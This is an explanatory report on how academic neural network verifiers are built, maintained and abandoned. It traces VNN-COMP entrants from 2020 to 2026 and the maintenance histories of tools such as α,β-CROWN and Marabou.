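# Maintenance, abandonment and reproducibility of academic neural network verifiers

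## What a neural network verifier is made of and what keeping it running requires

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained neural network and a stated property, and tries to prove that the network has the property for every input in some region, not just the inputs someone chose to test. The properties are usually narrow. A typical one requires an image classifier to keep the same label when no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Another comes from the field's oldest benchmark, an aircraft collision-avoidance network named ACAS Xu, and requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is directly ahead and closing.

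Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) count more than a dozen neural network verifiers in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. University groups wrote most of them, usually to support a paper, and a good many no longer install or run. This does little harm to the papers they supported, but it is a problem for an engineer who wants to use a proof in a safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy). The engineer has to run the verifier now and again each time someone retrains the network. How far anyone can rely on a verifier therefore depends on who repairs it as well as on its mathematics.

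### The problem and its two answers

Let N be the network, φ a condition on its inputs and ψ a condition on its outputs. The task, as Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, set it out, is to prove

∀x: φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x))

or to produce a counterexample. Verifiers work on the negated form:

∃x: φ(x) ∧ ¬ψ(N(x))

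The verifier returns *sat* if some input satisfies the negated property, meaning the property fails, and *unsat* if no input does, meaning the property holds. This tends to confuse newcomers, because *unsat* is the desired result. The usual file format for properties expresses only the negated form, so the user must negate the property by hand.

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how a verifier reaches an answer. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Two neurons compute z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. A ReLU function then replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the output is y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). The property to verify is that y < 3.5 for all allowed inputs, so the verifier searches for one where y ≥ 3.5.

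Interval bounds require the least computation of any method. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 is above 3.5, the result is inconclusive. The bound is loose because it allows z₁ and z₂ to both equal 2, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at once.

The next step is to split the square at x₂ = 0. In the half where x₂ is between 0 and 1, z₁ lies between −1 and 2 and z₂ between −2 and 1, so y is at most 2 + 1 = 3. The other half is the mirror image and has the same bound. The two halves cover the square and both bounds are below 3.5, so the answer is unsat. This method, called branch and bound, cuts an undecided problem into smaller cases and bounds each until all are decided. The true maximum of y is 2, so the stricter property y < 2.5 also holds, but proving it this way takes more cuts. Brix and colleagues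 note that the computation required grows exponentially with the depth of splitting. For the property y < 1.5, the answer is sat, because the input (1, 0) gives y = 2.

A verifier is *sound* if it never returns unsat when a counterexample exists, and *complete* if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Interval bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete; in the example they could only have returned "unknown". An adversarial attack, which searches for a counterexample, can establish sat, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Completeness is often conditional. MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, describes β-CROWN, a widely used branch-and-bound method, as complete for networks whose only nonlinear parts are piecewise linear, such as ReLUs.

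A safety case depends on soundness, but not every tool that answers unsat is sound. The yearly competition, VNN-COMP, admitted an unsound tool, SobolBox, in 2026. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from sampled points, and its author describes the resulting unsat answers as "high-confidence but unsound" in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). On the toy network, sampling would find outputs up to about 2 and correctly answer unsat, but it would not prove that no counterexample exists.

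Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but the deployed network computes with rounded floating-point numbers, so a property they prove may not hold for that network. Brix and colleagues judged that few or none of the tools entered in the VNN-COMP competition up to 2022 were sound when rounding is taken into account.

### The example as software

A verifier receives the problem as two files. One holds the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common format that stores a network as a graph of operators, here a matrix multiplication, a ReLU and a second multiplication. The network reader translates each operator into the verifier's own representation, and it can translate only the operators programmed into it. Bright, a verifier under development at the University of Kent, so far accepts fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. Developers also have to decide what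 an operator means, because ONNX has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation describes convolution in a single sentence with no formula, and that other entries refer to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for the details.

The other file holds the property in VNN-LIB. In version 2.0, released in December 2025, the toy query looks like this, leaving out the line with the version number:

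```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0]  1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1]  1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0]  3.5))
```

The last line is the negated property. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that the word `real` explicitly permits the verifier to ignore floating-point rounding, and that by using it, the query's author accepts that the answer may be unsound for that reason.

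Once both files are loaded, a machine-learning framework such as PyTorch stores the weights and does the arithmetic on a CPU or GPU. Bound propagation runs on top of it, computing limits on each neuron's value layer by layer. Competitive tools use linear bounds rather than intervals alone. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) stays on or below the line z/2 + 1. Adding that bound for z₁ and z₂ gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, because x₂ cancels, and so y ≤ 3 without any splitting. CROWN, published in 2018, bounds networks this way, and its successor α-CROWN also tunes the slopes of the lines.

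Some verifiers pass what remains to an LP or MILP solver. Both kinds of solver optimise linear functions under linear constraints, but in MILP some variables must also be whole numbers. NeuralSAT (George Mason University) uses the commercial solver Gurobi, nnenum (Stony Brook) uses the free GLPK, and n2v (Vanderbilt) uses the free HiGHS. A top-level branch-and-bound procedure decides what to split next.

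If the search finds a counterexample, someone can check it by running the network on that input. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 did this with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 under Python 3.12, and they fixed the versions because an input very close to the boundary may pass in one environment and fail in another. An unsat answer can't be checked this quickly, so anyone who accepts it is trusting every layer that produced it.

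| Layer | Typical dependency | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Network reader | ONNX and its operator sets | The ONNX open-source project |
| Property reader | VNN-LIB | A few academics, chiefly in Perth and Genoa |
| Framework | PyTorch, JAX or MATLAB | PyTorch Foundation, Google, MathWorks |
| Bound propagation | Own code or the library auto_LiRPA; CUDA for GPUs | The verifier's authors or the α,β-CROWN team; Nvidia |
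| LP/MILP solver | Gurobi, GLPK or HiGHS | Gurobi Optimization; two open-source projects |
| Branch and bound | Own code | The verifier's authors |
| Counterexample check | ONNX Runtime | Microsoft |

### What changes underneath

A verifier can stop working even if nobody changes its code, because most of these dependencies keep changing. The line of tools behind α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2021, 2022 and 2026, is about as well maintained as any, and someone still had to move it from TensorFlow to PyTorch and then to a new major version of PyTorch. The 2018 code for CROWN ran on TensorFlow 1.8 and 1.10, according to its entry in the software index Ecosyste.ms. *β-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) specified Python 3.7 and PyTorch 1.8. The current instructions for the group's bound-propagation library, auto_LiRPA's *Installation*, require at least Python 3.11 and PyTorch 2.0.

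Installing two verifiers on the same machine, which is necessary to cross-check one against the other, can also cause dependency conflicts. CAISAR is a platform that sends one specification to several verifiers. A build file for it, hosted by Frama-C, fixes α,β-CROWN to a single commit and installs packages from PyTorch, Nvidia and Gurobi channels in one command. According to a comment in the file, this produces versions of two Python libraries, Pillow and networkx, that differ from those PyRAT or nnenum expect. Auto-Verify, an installer for four academic verifiers, relies on the environment manager Miniconda to handle their separate environments. According to its instructions, other managers will not work, and even the closely related Anaconda sometimes fails.

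*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents a C++ version of α-CROWN, written because the existing versions ran only in Python. LeCates and Wu believe this complicates long-term use in production systems.

The standards also have few people working on them. Two master's students, with help from the original Italian team, were working on VNN-LIB 2.0 when Daggitt circulated the draft in *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard* (2025). In *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (2025), Daggitt offered the help of another team of students in upgrading existing verifiers. ONNX is a larger undertaking, but Roy and colleagues reported in 2026 that a working group formed in 2024 to define the meaning of a safety-related subset of it had not announced a release date.

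### Who does the repairs

Usually, a doctoral student writes an academic verifier to show that an idea for tighter bounds or better splitting works, publishes a paper, puts the code in a public repository and then graduates. The supervisor stays but seldom wrote the code, and the next student needs a new result more than a working copy of the old program. The 2026 competition entries show signs of this arrangement. The α,β-CROWN team names a student lead and a faculty adviser, and several other tools have one or two people behind them. AI coding tools offer a newer, faster route. Two people at Stony Brook used Claude Code to build vibecheck in two months and took second place, but the tool is too new to have a record of upkeep.

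The pattern is older than neural network verification. *Formal Methods* (2020), a guide to moving program-proving techniques into industry, describes the overwhelming majority of the field's tools as research prototypes without professional maintenance. *A case study in formal verification of a Java program* (2018) surveyed Java verifiers and found that many looked abandoned, some of those were no longer accessible, and most of the tools were unexpectedly hard to set up. Neither work covers neural networks, so they are better evidence about the incentives than about the rate of loss among neural network verifiers. Beyer's *Find, Use, and Conserve Tools for Formal Methods* (2024) adds that many tools fail to run simply because something they need is missing. At a birthday event for Andreas Podelski, who is associated with a family of software verifiers, Beyer described the possibility that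 Podelski might one day stop coming to the university as an open problem for keeping tools running.

### Available, installable, maintained, reproducible

A verifier is *available* if an outsider can obtain it, and *installable* if the outsider can also get it to run on a current machine. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA, placed third in the 2026 competition and is closed source, with a free licence for academic research. The volunteers behind the *VNN-LIB Solver Database* test installability with scripts that install each registered release once under Python 3.12, record what it supports and delete it. A pass shows only that the release could be installed on that machine on that day.

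A *maintained* tool has had a release, a merged fix or a competition entry in the twelve months to December 2026. A *dormant* tool has had none for one to two years. A *stopped* tool has had none for over two years, or its developers have declared it deprecated. These cut-offs are conventions. They measure activity rather than whether a tool runs or gives correct answers, and a stopped verifier may still run inside a preserved container.

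*Reproducible* describes a paper's results and its artifact, which is the software, data and scripts behind those results, packaged for others to run. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the proceedings of many of the field's conferences, defines three related terms in *Artifact Review and Badging*. Repeatability means that researchers can get their own result again. Reproducibility means that an independent group can get the result using the original artifact, and replicability means that an independent group can get it using an artifact built from scratch. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the last two terms, so a "replicated" badge issued before mid-May 2020 corresponds to "reproduced" today.

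Maintenance can work against reproducibility. The β-CROWN repository now holds only commands for rerunning the paper's experiments, and its instructions are to download α,β-CROWN, with no version specified. A reader who follows them gets the current code, which may not reproduce the 2021 results. For its competition entries, however, the α,β-CROWN team keeps a separate copy for reproducing the results and directs everyone else to the main version. The 2026 nnenum entry is also in a separate repository, under a team member's account. A competition entry is therefore good evidence that someone got a verifier running that summer, but weaker evidence about the repository an outsider would find through the original paper.

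## Which verifiers entered the yearly competition, 2020 to 2026

VNN-COMP has run every summer since 2020, and after each edition the organisers publish a report naming the tools that took part. Since 2021, teams have had to get their verifiers running on a rented machine, on that year's problems, by about mid-July. A verifier that nobody has maintained for a few years will often fail to run, so the seven lists of entrants are a rough record of which tools were still maintained.

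Thirty tools have entered at least once. In the table, a number is a tool's place, and a dot marks an entry in 2020, when the organisers named no winner. The results for 2020 to 2022 come from the three-year summary by Brix and colleagues, and the later results come from the yearly reports.

| Tool | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | • | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
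| α,β-CROWN | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NNV | • | 9 | – | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| NeuralSAT | – | – | – | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| PyRAT | – | – | – | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| CORA | – | – | – | – | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| SobolBox | – | – | – | – | – | 7 | 12 |
| vibecheck | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 |
| Bright | – | – | – | – | – | – | 7 |
| n2v | – | – | – | – | – | – | 8 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | – | – | – | – | 9 |
| ACT | – | – | – | – | – | – | 10 |
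| Agate | – | – | – | – | – | – | 13 |
| Marabou | – | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 | – | – |
| NeVer2 | – | – | – | – | 6 | – | – |
| FastBATLLNN | – | – | 9 | 7 | – | – | – |
| VeriNet | • | 2 | 3 | – | – | – | – |
| PeregriNN | • | – | 6 | – | – | – | – |
| Debona | – | 6 | 8 | – | – | – | – |
| MN-BaB | – | – | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| CGDTest | – | – | 5 | – | – | – | – |
| VeraPak | – | – | 10 | – | – | – | – |
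| AVeriNN | – | – | 11 | – | – | – | – |
| ERAN | • | 3 | – | – | – | – | – |
| OVAL | • | 3 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Venus | • | 7 | – | – | – | – | – |
| NV.jl | – | 10 | – | – | – | – | – |
| RPM | – | 11 | – | – | – | – | – |
| DNNF | – | 12 | – | – | – | – | – |
| MIPVerify | • | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Entrants** | **8** | **12** | **11** | **7** | **8** | **7** | **13** |

### Who came back

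Only nnenum has entered all seven competitions. α,β-CROWN has entered six and won each of them. These two, along with NeuralSAT, NNV and PyRAT, are the only tools that entered every year from 2023 to 2026. Of the 24 tools that first entered before 2026, 9 entered only once.

Several verifiers have finished in the top three and then not entered the following year. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) lists MN-BaB, from ETH Zurich, in second place and VeriNet, from Imperial College London, in third. Neither is among the seven tools in the next year's report, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023). Similarly, ERAN and OVAL shared third place in 2021 but did not enter in 2022, although Marabou, which had finished behind them, did.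 Of the four verifiers in the top three places in 2021, only one was in the competition two years later.

The next table counts, for each edition, how many of its entrants also entered one year later and three years later.

| Edition | Entrants | Entered again one year later | Entered again three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 2021 | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| 2022 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| 2023 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
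| 2024 | 8 | 6 | – |
| 2025 | 7 | 7 | – |

Over all editions, 34 of 53 entries (64%) had a successor the next year, and 13 of 38 (34%) had one three years later. The yearly rate rose around 2023. Of the 31 entries in the first three editions, 15 returned the following summer, compared with 19 of the 22 in the next three. This may be because most of the teams still entering by then meant to continue. The automated submission system, which made entering less work, is a less likely explanation because it was already in place in 2022, and only 4 of that year's 11 tools came back. With so few entries, one team's change of plan moves a year's rate by about ten percentage points.

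Many of the regular entrants also help to run the competition. Of the 13 tools in 2026, seven had teams that included a co-author of the report by Ladner and colleagues: CORA, NeuralSAT, nnenum, NNV, n2v, SuperSimple and vibecheck. Another co-author works at CEA-List, the institute that develops PyRAT. This need not affect the ranking, since scripts compute the scores and the raw results are public. But these labs have a reason that others lack to keep their tools fit for the competition, so their regular participation is poor evidence about academic verifiers in general.

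### How the rules force repairs

The 2020 edition, a "friendly competition", required little upkeep because the teams ran their tools on their own hardware and nobody else had to install them. The machines ranged from 4 to 40 CPUs and from 16 to 756 GB of memory, so the results were not comparable, as Brix and colleagues point out.

In 2021 the organisers moved the runs to Amazon Web Services (AWS) machines and required each team to submit scripts for installing and running its tool. The organisers then ran the scripts themselves. Many installations failed at first, and the organisers and teams had to debug them together by correspondence.

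An automated system replaced this in 2022. A team uses a web page to enter the address of its code repository, the commit (the identifier of one exact version of the code) and a script for any steps that follow installation, such as fetching a licence. The system starts a new AWS machine and runs the installation. If that succeeds, it runs the tool on a set of benchmarks and shuts the machine down. The team can follow the output live and try as often as it likes. According to the VNN-COMP website, a team now supplies three scripts, one to install the tool, one to prepare an instance (a single problem made up of a network, a property and a time limit) and one to run the tool on it.

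A new machine lacks the libraries already installed on a developer's laptop, so the installation script has to name and fetch each one. If a package has disappeared or a licence server no longer responds, the team finds out before the deadline. But a script can install a four-year-old version of PyTorch if that version is still available, so a tool can pass without anyone having adapted it to the current one. An entry also doesn't show that a tool works on newer GPUs, because the reports list the same three machine types every year from 2023 to 2026, and the only GPUs among them are Nvidia's V100 and A10G.

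Supporting the file formats also takes work. ONNX and VNN-LIB became compulsory in 2021, and a standard format for counterexamples followed in 2022. Under VNN-LIB 1.0, each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different syntax. Version 2.0 came with parsers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml, among others. In 2026 every benchmark in the main track still had a version 1.0 copy, which tools used when they could not parse the newer one. Ladner and colleagues want to drop that copy next year. If they do, a verifier that reads only version 1.0 will need new code to take part.

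The organisers define a *benchmark* as a set of related instances. The number of benchmarks, counting unscored and secondary ones, rose from 5 in 2020 to 13 in 2022 and 30 in 2026. The largest network had 855,600 parameters in 2020 and about 138 million in 2022. Most benchmarks return from one year to the next. Of the 30 in 2026, 25 had appeared in 2025, although the website asks proposers for a generator that can draw new instances from a random seed. Since 2024, participants have voted on which benchmarks enter the regular track. Those chosen by at least half of the participants are included, and the rest go to a separate extended track.

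This pressure has led developers to extend their tools. In 2022 nnenum's author used code from another project, DNNV, to rewrite max-pooling layers as ReLUs, which let nnenum analyse the large image network VGGNet. In 2026 its team reduced the memory that convolution layers need and added some support for residual connections. The same year, PyRAT's developers extended their tool to read properties with several networks and inputs, which VNN-LIB 2.0 had made possible.

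Scoring rewards this kind of breadth. A correct answer earns 10 points, and since 2023 a wrong one has cost 150, up from 100. If P(t, b) is the number of points that tool t collects on benchmark b, its final score is

score(t) = Σ_b 100 · P(t, b) / max_u P(u, b)

where the maximum runs over all tools u, and a negative total counts as zero. On the ACAS Xu benchmark in 2024, α,β-CROWN solved all 186 instances, which made 1,860 points and a benchmark score of 100. Marabou gave 179 correct answers and one wrong one, so it had 1,790 − 150 = 1,640 points and a score of 88.2.

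Every benchmark has the same weight, so a tool that cannot read a benchmark's networks loses as many points as one that fails on every instance. In 2023, FastBATLLNN, a verifier for a single special architecture, got the full 100 points on the one benchmark it could enter but finished last overall, while the winner scored 930.9. Brix and colleagues value the incentive to support every benchmark but suspect that it deters new teams.

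Small interface faults can lower a verifier's score as much as missing features. In 2024 NeuralSAT came last with a score of zero because it reported its counterexamples in a slightly wrong format. Once the organisers had corrected for this, it rose to second place with 1,113.1 points, as Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) explain in an appendix to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. Nobody noticed the error in time because the answers looked right on submission and the scoring scripts ran only afterwards. The organisers planned to run the scripts at submission from then on.

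Agate, a one-person project, also scored zero in 2026, after a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. The competition prompted its author, David Shriver, to fix the bug and extend the test suite to catch similar ones.

### What it costs and who pays

Müller and colleagues put the price of most of the 2022 machines at around three dollars an hour. No report gives a total cost, but the time limits allow an upper estimate. The limits for all instances in 2026 add up to 147.5 hours, so one complete run of one tool would cost at most about $440 at the 2022 price, and a run of all 13 tools about $5,800. The final runs probably cost much less, since tools solve many instances early and several teams skip whole benchmarks. The same calculation for 2022 gives at most about $230 per tool.

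Test runs add to the competition's costs, because the automated system lets teams repeat them freely and the competition pays. Ladner and colleagues published the evaluation platform in 2026 partly because of the high cost of running more and more tools on more and more benchmarks. A team can now set up the platform on its own server, where it runs the same steps inside a Docker container (a packaged software environment), and submit to AWS only when everything works. The organisers add that this would make it easier to stop using AWS altogether, but acknowledge that it assumes a team has a server to use.

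Organisations with a stake in the field have paid for the competition's computing. In 2022 the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich, whose researchers wrote MN-BaB, paid for the teams' test runs. The 2023 report names no sponsor for computing. CEA-List paid in 2024 and shared the bill with MathWorks in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 the sponsors were MathWorks and the company SafeIntelligence. MathWorks makes MATLAB, which CORA and NNV run on. The amounts are modest compared with a research grant, but no sponsor has paid for more than two editions, and the organisers were still inviting new sponsors on the website in 2026.

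The competition also depends on unpaid maintenance. The benchmarks and results from 2022 to 2024 are in repositories under the personal account of one organiser, Christopher Brix. The reports link to an account in the competition's name only from 2025 onwards. In 2026 the organisers singled out Volkan Şahin for thanks for developing and maintaining the evaluation system.

### What an entry proves

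An entry shows that some version of a tool installed and ran on a particular AWS machine in July of that year. It does not always show that anyone had worked on the tool since the previous July. Four tools have the same commit in two successive reports:

| Tool | Reports with the same commit | What else changed between them |
|---|---|---|
| FastBATLLNN | 2022 and 2023 | Nothing in the tool's own entry |
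| Marabou | 2023 and 2024 | The list of benchmarks |
| CORA | 2024 and 2025 | Repository address, description of the method |
| NeuralSAT | 2025 and 2026 | References to newer papers |

A repeated commit can mean that a team submitted last year's code unchanged, or that someone copied last year's paragraph into the new report and forgot to update the identifier. The nnenum entries show that text is copied between reports. The 2024 entry lists the same two features as "new this year" that the 2023 entry did, in the same words, although the commit is different.

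For CORA, copying is a much better explanation than unchanged code. The 2025 report gives a new repository address and describes a refinement procedure that was not in the 2024 report. It lists the same nine benchmarks for CORA as in 2024, although the results show the tool taking part in 14. CORA also moved from seventh place to fourth.

FastBATLLNN appears to have re-entered with its code unchanged. It had only one benchmark to solve, and the old code still solved it when the benchmark was used again. That is a respectable outcome, since a finished tool for a narrow task may need no changes for a year.

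It is harder to tell whether Marabou's code changed between 2023 and 2024. Its 2024 entry has a new list of benchmarks, so somebody edited the text, but it keeps a 2023 footnote about a fault on a vision-transformer benchmark that is no longer on the list. The footnote still states that the team is working on the problem. It may have remained because the code was unchanged or because the text was edited carelessly.

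It is also unclear from the reports whether NeuralSAT really ran the same commit again in 2026. The tool entered only the regular track that year, where every benchmark still had a version 1.0 property file, so code from mid-2025 could have read them all. But its measured start-up time fell from 5.9 to 3.2 seconds on the same type of machine, which suggests, but does not prove, that the code or its environment changed. The submission records might settle the question, because the automated system installs the exact commit each team submits.

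This report counts a tool as maintained if it entered the competition in the past twelve months. By that rule, all 13 tools entered in 2026 are maintained, including any that ran on the previous year's code. A merged fix or a release is stronger evidence that someone is still working on a tool.

Some verifiers have a separate repository for the competition, so a recent commit may be to code that few people use. α,β-CROWN and nnenum each keep one, and Agate, Bright and CORA entered from one in 2026, as MN-BaB had in 2022. To find out whether repairs made for the competition reached a tool's main version, an outsider has to compare that version with the competition repository.

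The rules let teams tune their tools' settings for each benchmark, and in practice for each network, since a tool can inspect the network and choose settings to match. The final instances are new, but teams see others of the same kind beforehand. The MN-BaB team selected its verification modes by hand for each benchmark or type of network. NNV used one approach for all benchmarks in 2023 and began to adapt it to each one in 2024. Brix and colleagues write that the right settings can make a large difference and are hard to find without detailed knowledge of the tool. An engineer who uses a verifier on a new network does so without the weeks of tuning that its developers did for the benchmarks.

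Two of the 2026 entries give some idea of how well verifiers perform without tuning. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple as a minimal tool to indicate what results non-experts can expect. It looks for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation, without splitting into cases. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, or 46%, against 94% for α,β-CROWN. Part of that gap comes from SuperSimple's simpler method, so the gap overstates the effect of tuning. NeuralSAT, which its developers say needs no tuning, solved 78%. If they are right, non-experts could hope for much better results than SuperSimple's, at least on problems that resemble the benchmarks.

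### What absence leaves open

Some blank cells in the table of entrants belong to abandoned projects, but the competition record doesn't show which, because verifiers sometimes miss a year and return. NNV was missing in 2022 and has entered every year since, and PeregriNN was missing in 2021 and came sixth in 2022.

Other teams planned to enter but do not appear in the table. In 2022, teams registered 18 tools and submitted 11. In 2021, they registered 15, and the three-year summary gives the number submitted as 13 in one place and 12 in another. Brix and colleagues suggest that many teams could not spare the effort to support the formats and the growing range of benchmarks. Two developers in India wrote INNVerS for the 2021 edition but never submitted it. SobolBox's author describes his tool as its spiritual successor. In 2025, eight teams submitted a tool, but one withdrew during the evaluation,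 and the report does not name it. A team that drops out may still have a verifier that works well on the networks it was built for.

Labs sometimes switch to a different tool. ETH Zurich entered ERAN in 2020 and 2021, then MN-BaB in 2022. The Stony Brook and Vanderbilt groups each entered an old and a new tool in 2026, and either group could reasonably enter only one next year.

Researchers have often stayed in the competition longer than their tools. Brix entered Debona in 2021 and 2022 and joined the α,β-CROWN team in 2023. Elena Botoeva, first author of a paper behind Venus, was on the NeVer2 team in 2024 and the Bright team in 2026. Shriver developed DNNF, which came last in 2021, and returned with Agate in 2026. This is encouraging for the field because the expertise stays, but it is less help to someone whose safety case depends on Debona or Venus.

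Marabou is the most prominent of the recent absentees. It came second in 2023 and third in 2024, and has not entered since. If the commit in the 2024 report is correct, the last version with a competition result dates from July 2023. Its developers were still active after that, since they published a paper on Marabou 2.0 at the Computer Aided Verification conference in 2024. Haoze Wu, who was on the Marabou team in 2024, also stayed involved with the competition and co-authored its 2025 and 2026 reports.

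## Verifiers that passed to new maintainers or were rewritten

Marabou has not entered the competition since 2024, but its developers have kept publishing. Tracking the people who worked on such a tool can help show whether it is still maintained. There are enough records to do this for five projects, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, PyRAT, NNV and nnenum. Some groups have extended the same code year after year, while others have written a new tool and either maintained or abandoned the old one.

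### α,β-CROWN, built up paper by paper

Work on α,β-CROWN began in 2020, according to the University of Illinois' *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. The award certificate from VNN-COMP (2021) for its first win names nine people at four universities: Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Columbia and the University of California, Los Angeles. Only one of the nine, Huan Zhang, was still on the team in 2026. Zhang leads the team as faculty adviser and has moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where all the other current members are also based.

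The rest of the team changes quickly. Xiangru Zhong was the student lead in both 2025 and 2026, but of the six other members in 2025, only Duo Zhou was still listed a year later. Ladner and colleagues record that four of the remaining five still worked on the verifier in 2026, though not on the competition's benchmarks. Six of the nine people on the 2026 team had not been on it in 2025.

The newcomers inherit code that earlier members extended with almost every paper they wrote:

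| Year | Addition | What it does | First author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CROWN | Bounds a network's outputs with linear functions | Huan Zhang |
| 2020 | auto_LiRPA | Computes such bounds automatically for many architectures | Kaidi Xu |
| 2021 | α-CROWN | Tunes the slopes of the bounding lines | Kaidi Xu |
| 2021 | β-CROWN | Makes use of the assumptions introduced by splitting | Shiqi Wang |
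| 2022 | GCP-CROWN | Adds cutting planes, extra constraints that tighten the bounds | Huan Zhang, jointly with two others |
| 2024 | GenBaB | Extends branch and bound to functions other than ReLU | Zhouxing Shi |
| 2024 | BICCOS | Derives cutting planes from the branch-and-bound search | Duo Zhou |

Zhang is the only person who is an author of all seven papers.

β-CROWN is a good example of how a new idea can fit into old code. Suppose the verifier has split on a neuron and is working on the case z ≥ 0, where it needs a lower bound on some quantity f(x). Ordinary bound propagation minimises f over the whole input region and makes little use of the assumption about z. β-CROWN first subtracts a multiple of z:

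min_{x : z(x) ≥ 0} f(x) ≥ max_{β ≥ 0} min_x [ f(x) − β·z(x) ]

Where z is at least zero, the subtracted term never raises the value, so every β gives a valid bound. The program searches for the β that gives the best bound. Bound propagation still handles the inner minimum, so the older code stays in use.

This gives doctoral students more reason than usual to keep the program working. A student with an idea for better cutting planes can add it to code that already reads ONNX files, runs on GPUs and wins competitions. In 2025 the team added Clip-and-Verify, a procedure that discards parts of a subproblem already proved. According to the team's entry in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, it can cut problem size and running time by more than half when verifying Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to show that a controlled system settles into a stable state.

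The α,β-CROWN team was slower to package the tool for outsiders, work that earns less credit. The developers of Vehicle, a language for specifying properties of networks, keep a list, *Verifier Backends*, of the verifiers they have considered connecting to it. They rejected α,β-CROWN on 14 April 2023, citing "Limited compatibility, no versioning or distribution". By then the tool had won two competitions, and it won a third that July. The list marks auto_LiRPA, the library inside α,β-CROWN, as still under consideration, with a note that it is available from the Python Package Index (PyPI).

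The objection may no longer hold, and the team has since worked on helping users. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which has five authors including Zhang, is a tutorial for control engineers who want to prove that a learned controller is safe and stable. A tutorial earns no points in the competition, so it is better evidence than another win that the team wants people elsewhere to use the tool.

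### Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex, published in 2017, was the first program to verify the ten standard properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Its running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds per property, and three tools solved all 186 instances.

Vehicle's list describes Reluplex as "Unmaintained and deprecated in favour of Marabou", and gives CROWN the same description, with auto_LiRPA as the replacement. Marabou, first published in 2019, began as a from-scratch reimplementation of Reluplex, according to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024). Three of the five Reluplex authors, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and Kyle Julian, were still among that paper's 17 authors. Wu and colleagues present version 2.0 as the existing tool with the features and components added since its first release, rather than as another rewrite.

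Isac (2026) explains Marabou's basic method in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*. Marabou turns the network and the negated property into linear equations, bounds on the variables and a list of ReLU constraints. An LP solver then looks for values that satisfy the equations and bounds, ignoring the ReLU constraints. If it finds none, the answer is unsat. If it finds values that also satisfy the ReLU constraints, the answer is sat. Otherwise Marabou picks a ReLU, splits the problem into a case where it is active and a case where it is inactive, and repeats the process on each.

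The toy network from earlier, with the property y < 3.5, shows how this works. Let a₁ and a₂ be the outputs of the two ReLUs, each between 0 and 2. The LP solver might first return x₁ = x₂ = 0 with a₁ = a₂ = 2. This gives y = 4, but the first ReLU should output 0 for these inputs. Marabou splits on that ReLU, giving one case with a₁ = 0, where y can't exceed 2, and one with a₁ = x₁ + x₂. The second case still allows x₁ = x₂ = 1 with a₂ = 2, so Marabou splits on the second ReLU too. In the two resulting cases, y is either 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂. Neither can exceed 2, so no case allows y ≥ 3.5 and the answer is unsat. On larger networks, Marabou uses bound propagation, among other methods, to rule out many cases early.

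Marabou was clearly maintained up to 2024, but whether anyone still maintains it is harder to establish. A snapshot from about September 2024, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / NeuralNetworkVerification / Marabou issue stats*, lists 72 merged changes in the preceding twelve months, at most 30 of them from a bot that updates dependencies. Issues took an average of 21 days to close in the past year, against ten months over the project's whole life. Apart from the bot, the accounts that proposed the most changes belonged to Haoze Wu, first author of the 2.0 paper, and Matthew Daggitt, who also works on Vehicle and VNN-LIB. Daggitt had also opened the most issues. Marabou is the only verifier Vehicle supports, so at least one of the people repairing Marabou had a practical need for it.

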